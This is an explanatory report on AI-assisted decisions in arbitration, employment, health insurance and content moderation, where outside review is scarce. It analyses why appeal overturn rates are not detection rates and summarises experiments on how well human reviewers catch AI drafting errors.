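# AI-Assisted Decisions in Institutions with Little Outside Review

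## Which institutions are these, and where does AI enter their decisions?

Private organisations decide many disputes that never reach a court. An arbitrator rules on a builder's unpaid invoice. An employer dismisses a warehouse worker and turns down the worker's appeal. A health insurer refuses to pay for another week in hospital, and a social media company removes a post and rejects the user's complaint. Such bodies are low-visibility institutions, meaning that they publish few of their decisions and people independent of them rarely re-examine whether a decision was right on the facts and the rules.

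Artificial intelligence now does part of this work. In an AI-assisted decision, AI summarises the file, recommends the outcome or writes some of the reasons, and a person or organisation issues the result as its own. One of the few detailed public accounts is *AI Arbitrator*, a page by the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading US arbitration provider, about its tool for disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Most uses are harder to see. Sarah Reynolds, a lawyer interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), said that confidentiality leaves it unclear how widely arbitrators use AI. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that concrete evidence of how much insurers use AI tools, and how well the tools work, is scarce.

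### How the four settings differ

| | Private arbitration | Employer's HR ruling | Health insurance claim | Content moderation appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One or more arbitrators, usually chosen by the parties | A manager, often with advice from HR | The insurer's staff or contractors | The platform's software and moderators |
| Reasons | Most rules now require them, but thin ones can pass | Expected for dismissals in Britain; mostly optional in the US | A denial letter, often hard to follow | Usually a short notice; EU law requires reasons |
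| Publication | Usually none | None | Usually none | Little; the EU keeps a public database of reasons, without the posts |
| Who may appeal | Neither side, unless both agreed to a private appeal | The worker, to another manager | The patient, or a doctor acting for the patient | The user; in the EU, also the person who reported the post |
| Outside look at the merits | Almost none; courts check for a few grave defects | Only if the worker brings a legal claim, and then within limits | In the US, independent review of many medical denials | In the EU, outside bodies whose decisions do not bind the platform; elsewhere very little |

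Parties to an arbitration deliberately give up the ordinary appeal. They agree to accept the arbitrator's decision, called an award, and a court can set it aside (cancel it) only for a defect on a short list. In the United States, *9 U.S.C. § 10* (2024) lists corruption, fraud, evident partiality, misconduct such as refusing to hear material evidence, and arbitrators exceeding their powers, but not ordinary mistakes of fact or law. A National Law Review article adds that an arbitrator need not follow the law unless the arbitration clause requires it. Quebec's list is similar. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court set aside an award that relied on invented authorities, but repeated the general rule that courts do not review even a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" award for correctness.

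A duty to give reasons does not guarantee much either. American arbitrators traditionally gave none unless the parties asked. Most rules now call for a reasoned award, but *But Is It Reasoned?* (2024), a *Judicature* article, gives examples of how little courts will accept. In a dispute over steel for a New York bridge, a sole arbitrator heard sixteen claims and counterclaims over seventeen days, then issued a list of who had won what. A judge sent it back. The arbitrator returned eleven pages that, according to the article, held little beyond vague summaries of each side's position and a stock sentence on whether the evidence sufficed. But the appeal court found "key factual findings" in those pages and upheld the award. A losing party who suspected that the arbitrator had overlooked an exhibit would have found very little in the award to help check.

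How far an employer's decision to dismiss someone can be reviewed depends mostly on the country. In Britain, Acas, the public body for workplace disputes, tells employers in its *Code of Practice on discipline and grievance procedures* (2015) to establish the facts, give reasons for a dismissal and allow an internal appeal, "wherever possible" to a manager with no earlier part in the case. An employment tribunal will take the code into account, but only if the worker brings a claim. Acas (2026) has since consulted on a new draft that keeps the basic steps. In every US state except Montana, employment is at-will by default. According to *The At-Will Presumption*, from the National Conference of State Legislatures, this means an employer can dismiss someone for any lawful reason or for none. The worker may therefore receive no reasons to check.

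Insurers and platforms formally offer more ways to challenge a decision. After an internal appeal, a US patient can take many medical denials to external review, where a body independent of the insurer reconsiders the merits. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives users a right to reasons and an internal complaint, and lets them go on to a certified outside body. But the affected person has to start each challenge, and Mello and colleagues note that patients appeal only a small fraction of denials, partly because the denial letters are so hard to understand.

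### Why courts are easier to check

Some of the best-documented AI errors come from courts. A Georgia trial judge refused to reopen a divorce in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. The wife pointed out the fictitious cases on appeal, and in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order and directed a new hearing. The court suspected generative AI but made no finding about how the cases got into the order. It did not need one, because anyone with access to a law library could confirm that the cases did not exist.

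That summer two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. A law clerk had used one AI tool and an intern had used another. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes misquoted state law, references to people who were not in the case and fake quotations attributed to defendants. Both judges said an early draft had been issued without the usual review in chambers.

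In court, an opposing party has a motive to read the reasons for a ruling closely. Courts also publish most of their rulings, so outsiders can read them, and a higher court can reverse them. In May 2026, for example, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated an order denying a convicted murderer a new trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026). The trial court had used a prosecutor's brief that cited non-existent cases.

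Nobody knows how many similar orders have stood, because only the ones that somebody caught are on record. Other institutions lack many of the checks that exposed these orders. The loser in an arbitration can read the award and find a false citation, but may have no court that will hear a complaint about a plain legal error. Outsiders seldom get to read the award. For example, an American Bar Association summary of the American Arbitration Association's construction rules points to a duty on the association and the arbitrator to keep the award confidential. When a worker is dismissed, the employer is both the opposing party and the one who decides the case.

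### One file, four points of entry

Mrs Hallam, an invented patient, is 74 and in a rehabilitation hospital after a hip operation. Her doctor asks the insurer to pay for two more weeks. The file is 130 pages long, and on page 88 a nurse has noted that Mrs Hallam lives alone on the third floor of a building with no lift.

AI first enters when somebody has to read all this. A language model, which is software that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, condenses the file to a page for the insurer's reviewer and leaves out the nurse's note. Omitted evidence is the typical error at this point. Every sentence in the summary may be true, so the reviewer would have to go back to the file to find the gap. Mrs Hallam's doctor would notice it immediately, but insurers do not ordinarily send the doctor the reviewer's summary. The American Arbitration Association handles this better by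 letting the parties check and correct the AI's summaries of their claims and evidence before the arbitrator decides.

Next, a predictive tool compares Mrs Hallam's age, diagnosis and mobility with those of past patients and recommends a discharge date four days away. nH Predict, the subject of litigation against the insurer UnitedHealth, is a tool of this general kind. If the insurer relaxed its coverage policy in January but the tool learned from decisions made under the old one, the recommendation follows the wrong policy. Mrs Hallam sees only the result, but a reviewer who knows the new policy could notice the error if the tool showed what the date was based on. Mello and colleagues report that predictive models offer little information of that sort.

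The reviewer accepts the date, and a language model drafts the denial letter. The draft includes an invented fact, that Mrs Hallam "climbed twelve stairs unaided on 3 March", which no therapist recorded. It also cites a nonexistent section of the insurer's coverage manual as the grounds for refusal. Mrs Hallam knows she climbed no stairs, but the fabricated citation is harder for her to detect. Invented citations often have every feature of real ones, as the Quebec Superior Court observed, and only careful scrutiny exposes them. In an arbitration, the losing side's lawyer would probably look up the reference, but a patient recovering from surgery may well not.

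Using AI to draft reasons could change the outcomes of decisions as well as their wording. The Quebec judge wrote, quoting an earlier appeal ruling, that decision-makers often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to give reasons for it. A reviewer who edits a finished draft can skip that test. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on judges' experience and has not been measured.

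Mrs Hallam appeals, and her doctor encloses the nurse's note. A language model prepares the reply from the original one-page summary. The reply is courteous and fluent, but the reason given is that her mobility scores do not support a longer stay, and her appeal was about the stairs at home. She and her doctor can see that this reason does not fit her file, though it might fit another patient's. A second reviewer inside the insurer could see it too, if they read the appeal papers instead of relying on the summary. So could an external reviewer, if the dispute gets that far.

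Nearly all of them would miss that the letters don't give the actual reason for the refusal. The predicted discharge date drove it, yet both letters are about medical necessity and neither mentions a prediction. Stated reasons, the written explanation that comes with a decision, may or may not be what produced the outcome, and you can't tell from the letter alone.

The paperwork differs in the other settings, but AI can be used at similar points. An HR investigator can ask a model to condense six witness interviews and then draft the dismissal letter. On an online platform, the whole file may be one post, so there is little to summarise and the scoring matters more. A tool that sorts posts into permitted and forbidden may flag someone who quotes an insult to condemn it.

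### Scoring tools and language models fail differently

A scoring tool takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number or a category. Its mistakes tend to repeat. If it has no input for help at home, it will tend to be wrong in the same direction about Mrs Hallam and other patients in her position. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) notes that tools for judging when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data about social support at home.

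A tool that learns from an insurer's past decisions can also learn its past errors. Mello and colleagues describe this risk in software that predicts which appeals will succeed. If an insurer has habitually refused a treatment and rejected the appeals, the software predicts that the next appeal will fail, which gives the insurer a reason to refuse again. Each file may look normal on its own, so to find such an error, someone has to compare many files and have a way to determine the right answers independently of the insurer's history.

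A language model's fabrications are more scattered. It may summarise fifty files faithfully and make up a therapist's note in the fifty-first, so accuracy on earlier files doesn't ensure accuracy on the present one. But a reader needs only that file to catch the error, by looking for the note. Stanford Health Policy reports that better models and safeguards are making such drafting work increasingly feasible. Even if errors become rarer, those that remain will look no more suspicious than before.

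These categories overlap. A language model can recommend outcomes as well as write. The AAA's tool analyses the issues and then proposes an award, so it could in principle both favour one side consistently and invent a source. An institution can also combine the two, using a score to decide the outcome and a language model to write the explanation. In that case, if Mrs Hallam proves that she never climbed the stairs, she refutes the explanation in the letter but doesn't change the score that decided the outcome.

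Before any of these errors reaches her, it has to pass sign-off review, the check by the person who approves the AI's recommendation or draft. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves (European Commission, *Article 14*).

Mello and colleagues worry that an AI summary gives a medical reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer well before the reviewer signs off. They would have insurers attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-curated summary or an AI recommendation to deny. The American Arbitration Association instead has a human arbitrator read the AI's analysis and draft award, change what seems wrong, and sign. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* acknowledges hallucinated citations, unsupported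 conclusions and confident errors as known risks of unguided AI, and this human review is the association's main answer to them.

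## What is a detection rate, and why is an overturn rate not one?

A human arbitrator who corrects an AI's draft is one check on the AI's errors, and an appeal by the losing side is another. To judge how well either check works, we need to know how many wrong decisions reached it and how many of those it caught. Institutions seldom publish these numbers. Some publish how often appeals succeed, which is easy to mistake for the share of wrong decisions that appeals catch.

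Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests for treatment, and 200 of those refusals are wrong. A hundred of the patients appeal.

| | Refusals | Appealed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 200 | 60 | 54 |
| Right | 800 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 62 |

The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer reverses in whole or in part, here 62%. The detection rate is the share of wrong decisions that a check flags as wrong. Appeals exposed 54 of the 200 wrong refusals, so the detection rate is 27%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct decisions that a check flags as wrong, here 8 out of 800, or 1%.

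The insurer can calculate the appeal rate and the overturn rate from the bottom row, which it has on file. The detection and false alarm rates depend on the two rows above, which nobody can fill in without reviewing the refusals, including the 900 that no one appealed. The overturn rate can rise while the detection rate falls. If only 20 patients had appealed, each pointing to a glaring error, and 19 had won, the overturn rate would be 95% and the detection rate under 10%.

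For people whose decisions really were wrong, detection through appeals is a product of three chances:

detection rate = chance of noticing a problem × chance of then appealing × chance of then winning

Suppose that 120 of the 200 wrongly refused patients notice something wrong, 60 of those appeal, and 54 win. The detection rate is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27, or 27%. A flawless reviewer would raise it only to 30%, because 140 of the 200 patients never appeal. If all 200 noticed the problem, and the same proportions went on to appeal and win, the detection rate would be 45%.

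Surveys give some idea of how many people never appeal. *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, a 2025 Commonwealth Fund survey of 4,589 privately insured adults, found that about a fifth said an insurer had refused to cover care that a doctor recommended for them or a relative. Only about half of those appealed. Many of the others thought appealing would make no difference, doubted that they had the right, or did not know whom to contact. But the survey could not establish which refusals were wrong, so it does not show how likely a wrongly refused patient is to appeal.

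### What the Medicare Advantage figures leave open

Some of the fullest public figures come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Its insurers require advance approval, called prior authorization, for many expensive services. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024 in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, again in full or in part.

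Multiplying 0.115 by 0.807 gives 0.093, so insurers reversed about 9.3% of all denials, or roughly 380,000. Nobody appealed the other 88.5%, about 3.6 million. Let *e* be the wrongful share among these unappealed denials. Assume for the moment that every reversal corrected an error and that every denial upheld on appeal was right. Then:

detection rate = 0.093 / (0.093 + 0.885*e*)

The top of the fraction is the wrong denials that appeals caught. The bottom adds the ones they missed.

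| Wrongful share of unappealed denials (*e*) | Wrong denials missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 180,000 | 68% |
| 13% | about 470,000 | 45% |
| 40% | about 1.5 million | 21% |
| 80.7% | about 2.9 million | 11.5% |

The 13% is the share of denials that a 2022 federal audit found to be wrongful. In the bottom row, unappealed denials are wrong as often as appealed ones, so the detection rate equals the appeal rate. The published figures don't show which row is right, so an insurer could use them to argue that appeals catch two-thirds of its mistakes, and a patients' group could use them to argue for a ninth.

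An overturn rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of denials were appealed. The inspector general of the US health department examined requests made to 19 Medicare Advantage organisations in June 2024. For admission to a skilled nursing facility, which offers short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that patients appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals. For inpatient rehabilitation, the figures were 31% and 43%, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The overturn rate for nursing facilities was more than twice the rate for rehabilitation, but appeals reversed about 17% of all nursing-facility denials and 13% of all rehabilitation denials, a much smaller difference.

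For 2025, most of the newly published figures don't allow even this much. A federal rule now requires many insurers to post their results, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives overturn rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. But insurers have to publish only percentages, not the number of denials or appeals, so an insurer that reports a 0% overturn rate may have rejected every appeal or received none. The 67% also isn't evidence that the Medicare Advantage rate fell from 80.7%, because it covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests.

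Appeals data can still disprove a claim about accuracy. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper about content moderation, points out that reversals set a minimum for the number of wrong decisions, if they are genuine admissions of error. The minimum is low when few people appeal, but it still holds. Suppose the Medicare Advantage insurers had claimed that 95% of their 2024 denials were correct. They reversed 9.3% of those denials, so the claim could be true only if nearly half of the reversals corrected no error.

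### Why a reversal may not be a corrected error

Many reversals may not have corrected an error. Insurers often say that the original request lacked the necessary paperwork, and KFF accepts this as a possible reason for the high overturn rate. If a doctor forgets to send the scan that justifies an operation, the insurer may be right to refuse the request at first and approve it when the scan arrives. The patient has still waited, but a better reviewer would also have refused the incomplete request.

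Healthcare Brew's *Medicare Advantage organizations are denying some post-acute care at high rates* reports that the insurers' trade group, America's Health Insurance Plans, similarly objected that the inspector general had not looked at why plans refused care and so could not assume that the plans had erred. That is a fair point about any single reversal. It is harder to accept as a full explanation for nursing facilities, where insurers reversed their denials in 95% of appeals, and the inspector general concluded that some patients had been refused care they medically needed. The plans' reasons for denials would help settle the matter, but KFF told Healthcare Brew that plans don't typically publish them.

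British data show how much the reasons for reversals can vary. People who are refused Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, can appeal to an independent tribunal. In a written answer to Parliament, *Personal Independence Payment*, Davies (2024) gave the main reason for each reversal. In the first nine months of 2023, new documents accounted for 1% of reversals, down from 15% in 2016, and spoken evidence for 37%. In 56% of cases the tribunal reached a different conclusion on substantially the same facts. The department recorded only one reason per case and advised caution with the data. Late paperwork may matter more in insurance, where a doctor can resubmit the request with fuller notes. Still, the British figures are a reason to be wary of assuming that missing documents explain most reversals.

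A different conclusion on the same facts doesn't prove an error either, because the second reviewer may just be more lenient. According to *Veterans' Benefits*, a 2002 US government report, the veterans' department acknowledged that equally competent adjudicators could often read the same evidence and decide differently. AHA, the US hospitals' association, notes in its summary of the inspector general's findings that overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%. Some of that spread may come from worse first decisions and some from more lenient reviewers, but the rates alone don't show how much comes from each.

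An appeal can also succeed because circumstances have changed since the original decision. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) surveyed people about the panels that hear appeals over school places. Respondents said the reasons appeals succeed include mistakes in applying the admission rules and recent changes in a family's situation. When the family's situation has changed, the school may have been right at the time it decided.

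An insurer may also reverse a denial because defending it costs too much. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and if that reviewer disagrees, the plan's public quality rating falls. KFF suggests that insurers that expect few appeals may prefer to grant the ones they get. Medicaid managed care and the federal marketplace have no such automatic review, and their overturn rates are lower. The inspector general has suggested that automatic review makes insurers review their own denials more carefully, which would also fit this difference in rates.

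Mrs Hallam's case shows another difficulty in deciding what counts as an error. If the insurer reversed its denial after reading the nurse's note, it might well record the reason as "new documentation". But the note had been in the file all along, and was new only to a reviewer who had relied on the AI summary.

This changes the detection rate. If only half of the 2024 reversals corrected real errors and 13% of unappealed denials were wrong, appeals caught 29% of wrong denials instead of 45%. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* recommends a direct measurement in which reviewers decide a sample of successful appeals again by the original standard, without knowing how the appeals ended. Reviewers of insurance denials would also need the file as it stood on the day of the first decision.

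### Mistakes that nobody wants to appeal

The calculation so far covers only denials. Medicare Advantage insurers also approved 48.7 million requests in full in 2024, and a patient who receives treatment that the rules don't cover has no reason to complain. If 1% of those approvals were wrong, insurers would have made about 487,000 mistakes, more than the number of denials reversed on appeal.

Somebody else has to look for errors that the people affected have no reason to appeal. In HHS OIG's *Nearly All Skilled Nursing Services Provided by Pinnacle Multicare*, federal auditors recommended that a nursing and rehabilitation centre refund $31.2 million for services that did not meet Medicare's payment requirements. The centre had been paid and its patients had received the services, so an appeal would never have exposed the problem.

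Arbitration is less lopsided, because an error in one party's favour normally harms the other. The harmed party has a motive to object but usually can't appeal on the merits. An employer's ruling can also err in either direction. If a manager wrongly clears a colleague of bullying, the colleague won't appeal, and the person who complained may not be told enough to do so.

### Shavell's case for relying on appeals

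Many institutions let the losing side, rather than the higher body, choose which cases are reviewed. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, gave an economic explanation. People who lose often know something about whether the decision was wrong. A builder, for example, may know that the arbitrator ignored a signed delivery note. Because appealing takes time and money, people with good reason to expect success are more likely to appeal than people who know they deserved to lose. The reviewing body therefore receives a set of cases in which errors are unusually common, without having to search for them. Shavell argued that this can be cheaper than making every first decision more careful.

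At the invented insurer, patients appealed 30% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones. This meant that 60 of the 100 appeals concerned wrong refusals, whereas 100 refusals picked at random would have contained about 20 wrong ones. The appeal reviewer therefore found three times as many errors for the same amount of reading, but 140 of the 200 wrong refusals never reached that reviewer. Shavell's argument concerns how efficiently appeals find errors, rather than what share of all errors they find.

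If the argument holds for Medicare Advantage, unappealed denials would be wrong less often than appealed ones, and the bottom row of the detection table would be too pessimistic. The size of the gap depends on how well patients can tell a wrong denial from a right one and how burdensome it is for them to appeal.

In an example from *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell 2010), a full appeal costs society $100,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000, so an appeal is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 40%. Someone with a 25% chance should not bring one. But suppose a court could take a preliminary look for $20,000 and sort cases into those with a 10% chance and those with a 90% chance. A case that started at 25% has an 18.75% chance of landing in the stronger group, where a full appeal is worth $125,000 after costs. The preliminary look is therefore worth about $23,400,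 slightly more than it costs, so it can justify pursuing some cases that would not be worth taking straight to a full appeal.

Edward Schwartz argues in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that only people with legitimate grounds appeal in Shavell's original model. A reviewer who knew this could reverse every appeal without reading it, and people with hopeless cases would then start appealing too. Shavell (1996) disagreed in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*. In his model, judges decide based on what happened at trial and infer nothing from the fact that someone appealed. The concern still applies to insurers to some extent. If patients learned that 95% of nursing-facility appeals succeed, more of them would probably appeal, including some whose denials were correct. The overturn rate might then fall even if the insurer's accuracy did not change.

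Appeals may also prevent errors. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) argues that the threat of reversal leads decision-makers to choose better, a benefit that a detection rate would not capture. But the threat has to be credible, and it is weaker for an insurer that expects about one denial in nine to be appealed than for a judge who expects the losing party's lawyer to appeal.

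### When people cannot tell, or cannot afford to appeal

Immigration courts offer a large test of the theory. Some US immigration judges order deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues. Hausman (2016), in *The Failure of Immigration Appeals*, found that the appeals board did not reverse the harsher judges more often, as it should if they make more wrong orders and people with wrong orders are more likely to appeal. He had records of over two million cases from the early 1990s to 2014 and studied people who were never in detention (Stanford News, *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows*, 2015). Harsher judges also worked faster, which left people less time to find a lawyer, and people without lawyers rarely appealed. The board therefore seldom saw the cases where the harsher judges were most likely to be wrong.

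Hausman did not re-decide the cases, so he could not count the wrong orders. But his result seriously undermines the use of a low overturn rate as proof of good decisions, because a judge can keep that rate down by hurrying people through without lawyers. Hausman proposed that the board also review some cases chosen at random, as the US Social Security appeals council already does.

Money influences who appeals even when anyone can. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, homeowners can challenge the valuation that determines their property tax. *Fairness Drift* (2026) found that both appeals and the resulting reductions rose steeply with home value. An owner with a large tax bill has more to gain from the same paperwork. The effect was limited, and appeals did not cancel out the gains in fairness from the county's new valuation algorithm. Even people who notice a problem may not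 know how to challenge it. Gupta (2024) reports that among insured Americans who didn't challenge a medical bill they thought their plan should have covered, over half of those on low incomes did not know their rights or whom to contact.

Some people pay the bill rather than appeal a denial. Oscar, who took part in a Commonwealth Fund focus group, paid for lab tests that his insurer had refused to cover, because he was busy and worried about his credit record. His insurer's appeal statistics would not include his case.

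Shavell's sorting depends on losers having information about the error, so people who don't know why they lost pose a different problem for the theory. Mrs Hallam never learned of the predicted discharge date, so she may appeal because she feels unwell or because her daughter urges her to, but not because she knows the prediction was wrong. If none of the invented insurer's patients knew the reason for their refusal, and 10% appealed whether the refusal was right or wrong, the 100 appeals would contain about 20 wrong refusals, no more than a random sample of 100 refusals would. No one seems to have measured how much hidden reasons weaken the sorting in real appeals.

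Individual complaints might still expose a faulty scoring tool if someone put them together. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes a method that uses reports from affected people to find groups that a system harms more than others. In tests on vaccine incident reports and mortgage decisions, where the researchers already knew which groups fared worse, the method identified those groups from a fairly small number of reports. It relies on assumptions about how readily different groups report harm. If patients who live alone are more likely to get a wrong discharge date but less likely to appeal it, a simple count of appeals could make the tool look safest for them.

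## Does the person who signs the decision catch the AI's errors?

Unlike appeals, which cover only the decisions that somebody challenges, sign-off review can cover every decision, because a person approves each AI recommendation or draft before it goes out. In Mrs Hallam's case, that person approved a letter about her climbing twelve stairs, which she never did.

To measure how well reviewers catch the AI's errors, researchers plant mistakes in some cases. Because they know which drafts are wrong, they can calculate both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

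### Physicians who missed most of the errors

In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and could edit each one before "sending" it. Four drafts contained a significant error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed signs of a possible blood clot. Five of the 20 physicians noticed that the fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

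PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one of the 20 physicians fixed all four drafts, and at least 13 (65%) missed each error. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least a fifth must have edited it and still left the error in. An insurer that counted edits as proof of careful review would wrongly conclude that those physicians had reviewed the draft carefully.

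The experiment was small and the patients were fictitious. Neither summary gives a false alarm rate, so it is unclear how many good drafts the physicians changed needlessly. Still, the result suggests how many errors sign-off review might leave for appeals to catch. The invented insurer in the previous section issued 200 wrong refusals. If its reviewers had already caught a third of the AI's wrong refusals, the AI must have drafted 300. Reviewers would have stopped 100 and appeals would have reversed another 54, leaving 146, or nearly half, uncorrected.

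The physicians caught omissions and false statements at roughly the same rate, between a quarter and a third, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The paper also lists results from other experiments. In a study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who had the source document beside them caught 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists tested by Shen and colleagues caught an average of 61.8% of missing words, with individual rates from 42% to 92%, though the surrounding text could reveal the gap. Two physicians who judged whether medical notes contained an error were right 81% and 69% of the time, but those figures measure overall accuracy, not the share of errors they caught.

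Fox and colleagues regard the 50.4% as an optimistic upper bound. Mrs Hallam's reviewer had a worse chance of catching the error than those clinicians did, because the reviewer had only the one-page summary on the desk and no particular reason to open the file at page 88.

### Noticing an error without acting on it

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) also measured false alarms. Twelve experts with teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Then they saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which gave 26 usable planted errors. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

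Reviewers caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught bigger errors more often, finding 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

A 10% false alarm rate is more of a problem when errors are rare. About a quarter of the AI scores in this comparison were wrong, but suppose an insurer's AI gets only 50 of 1,000 drafts wrong. Reviewers with the experts' rates would catch 22 of the 50 errors and object to 95 of the 950 correct drafts, so the AI would be right about four out of five times they objected. They might reasonably conclude that objecting is a waste of time. Biro and colleagues suggested something similar about their physicians, who may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

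The experts seldom changed their own scores, even when they disagreed with the AI. They revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad output without changing their rating. But the experts had already recorded their own scores, so keeping them was often the right response when the AI was wrong. Only 17% of the revisions they made after seeing a planted error moved towards the false score and away from the right one, which is about 11 scores out of 312.

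In ordinary sign-off review, the AI's draft goes out unless the reviewer changes it, so a reviewer who feels uneasy about an error but does nothing still approves it.

### Law students who did better with AI

When someone sued by a creditor never responds, the court can grant the creditor a default judgment. Nobody argues the other side, so court staff have to find any faults in the creditor's papers. In Los Angeles, people respond to only 6% of debt collection cases, and the court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 92 default judgment requests. The court had rejected none of them, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether.

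The researchers built an assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and explains why, with links to quoted passages in the case file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant, for up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time.

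| Defect in the creditor's papers | Number | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | False alarms without AI | False alarms with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should have prevented judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 18% | 9% |
| Should have reduced the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% | 7% | 9% |
| Needed corrected papers | 44 | 86% | 89% | 31% | 18% |

With so few defects, one case can change these percentages a lot. The improvement is one extra case in the first row and six in the second.

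The table counts creditors' errors, not the AI's. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the AI assistant's errors but followed some wrong recommendations on points that other students, working without the assistant, got right. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, so students would have done better even by accepting everything it recommended. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven, though the researchers did not show that this difference was more than chance.

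This helps reconcile the students' results with the physicians'. Suppose reviewers working alone get 85 cases in 100 right, and an AI gets 95 right. If the reviewers correct one of the AI's five mistakes and accept all its other recommendations, they get 96 right. Their accuracy rises by 11 points, even though they catch only 20% of the AI's errors. Likewise, the physicians' detection rate doesn't show whether they would have written better replies without AI.

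The tasks differed too. A law student had to answer narrow questions, such as whether a sworn statement supported the date of the last payment, and could open the quoted page. The largest gains came on requirements that otherwise meant searching many pages for one fact. A physician had to judge a whole reply, and in the blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts the AI had missed a diagnosis, so there was no sentence the physician could look up to find the error.

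### HR staff and judges

In HR, an AI's error may not be visible in any single case. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone. Others saw recommendations from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those who saw the generic AI's recommendations that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how it weighed each characteristic.

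Professionals given the generic AI followed it as readily as others followed the fair AI. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, whereas those with the generic AI favoured men. The experiment didn't measure how often people catch the AI's errors, because choosing a man over a woman isn't an error in itself. The discrimination appears only across many choices, so a manager who signs one decision at a time can't see it.

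Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, so automation bias doesn't fully describe what happened. They also overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. *BiasLab* (2026) reports another experiment, in which people chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time but selected from all groups equally without it. Given this difference, it would be unwise to assume that a reliance rate from one workplace applies to another. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded from the experiment with HR and banking staff that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

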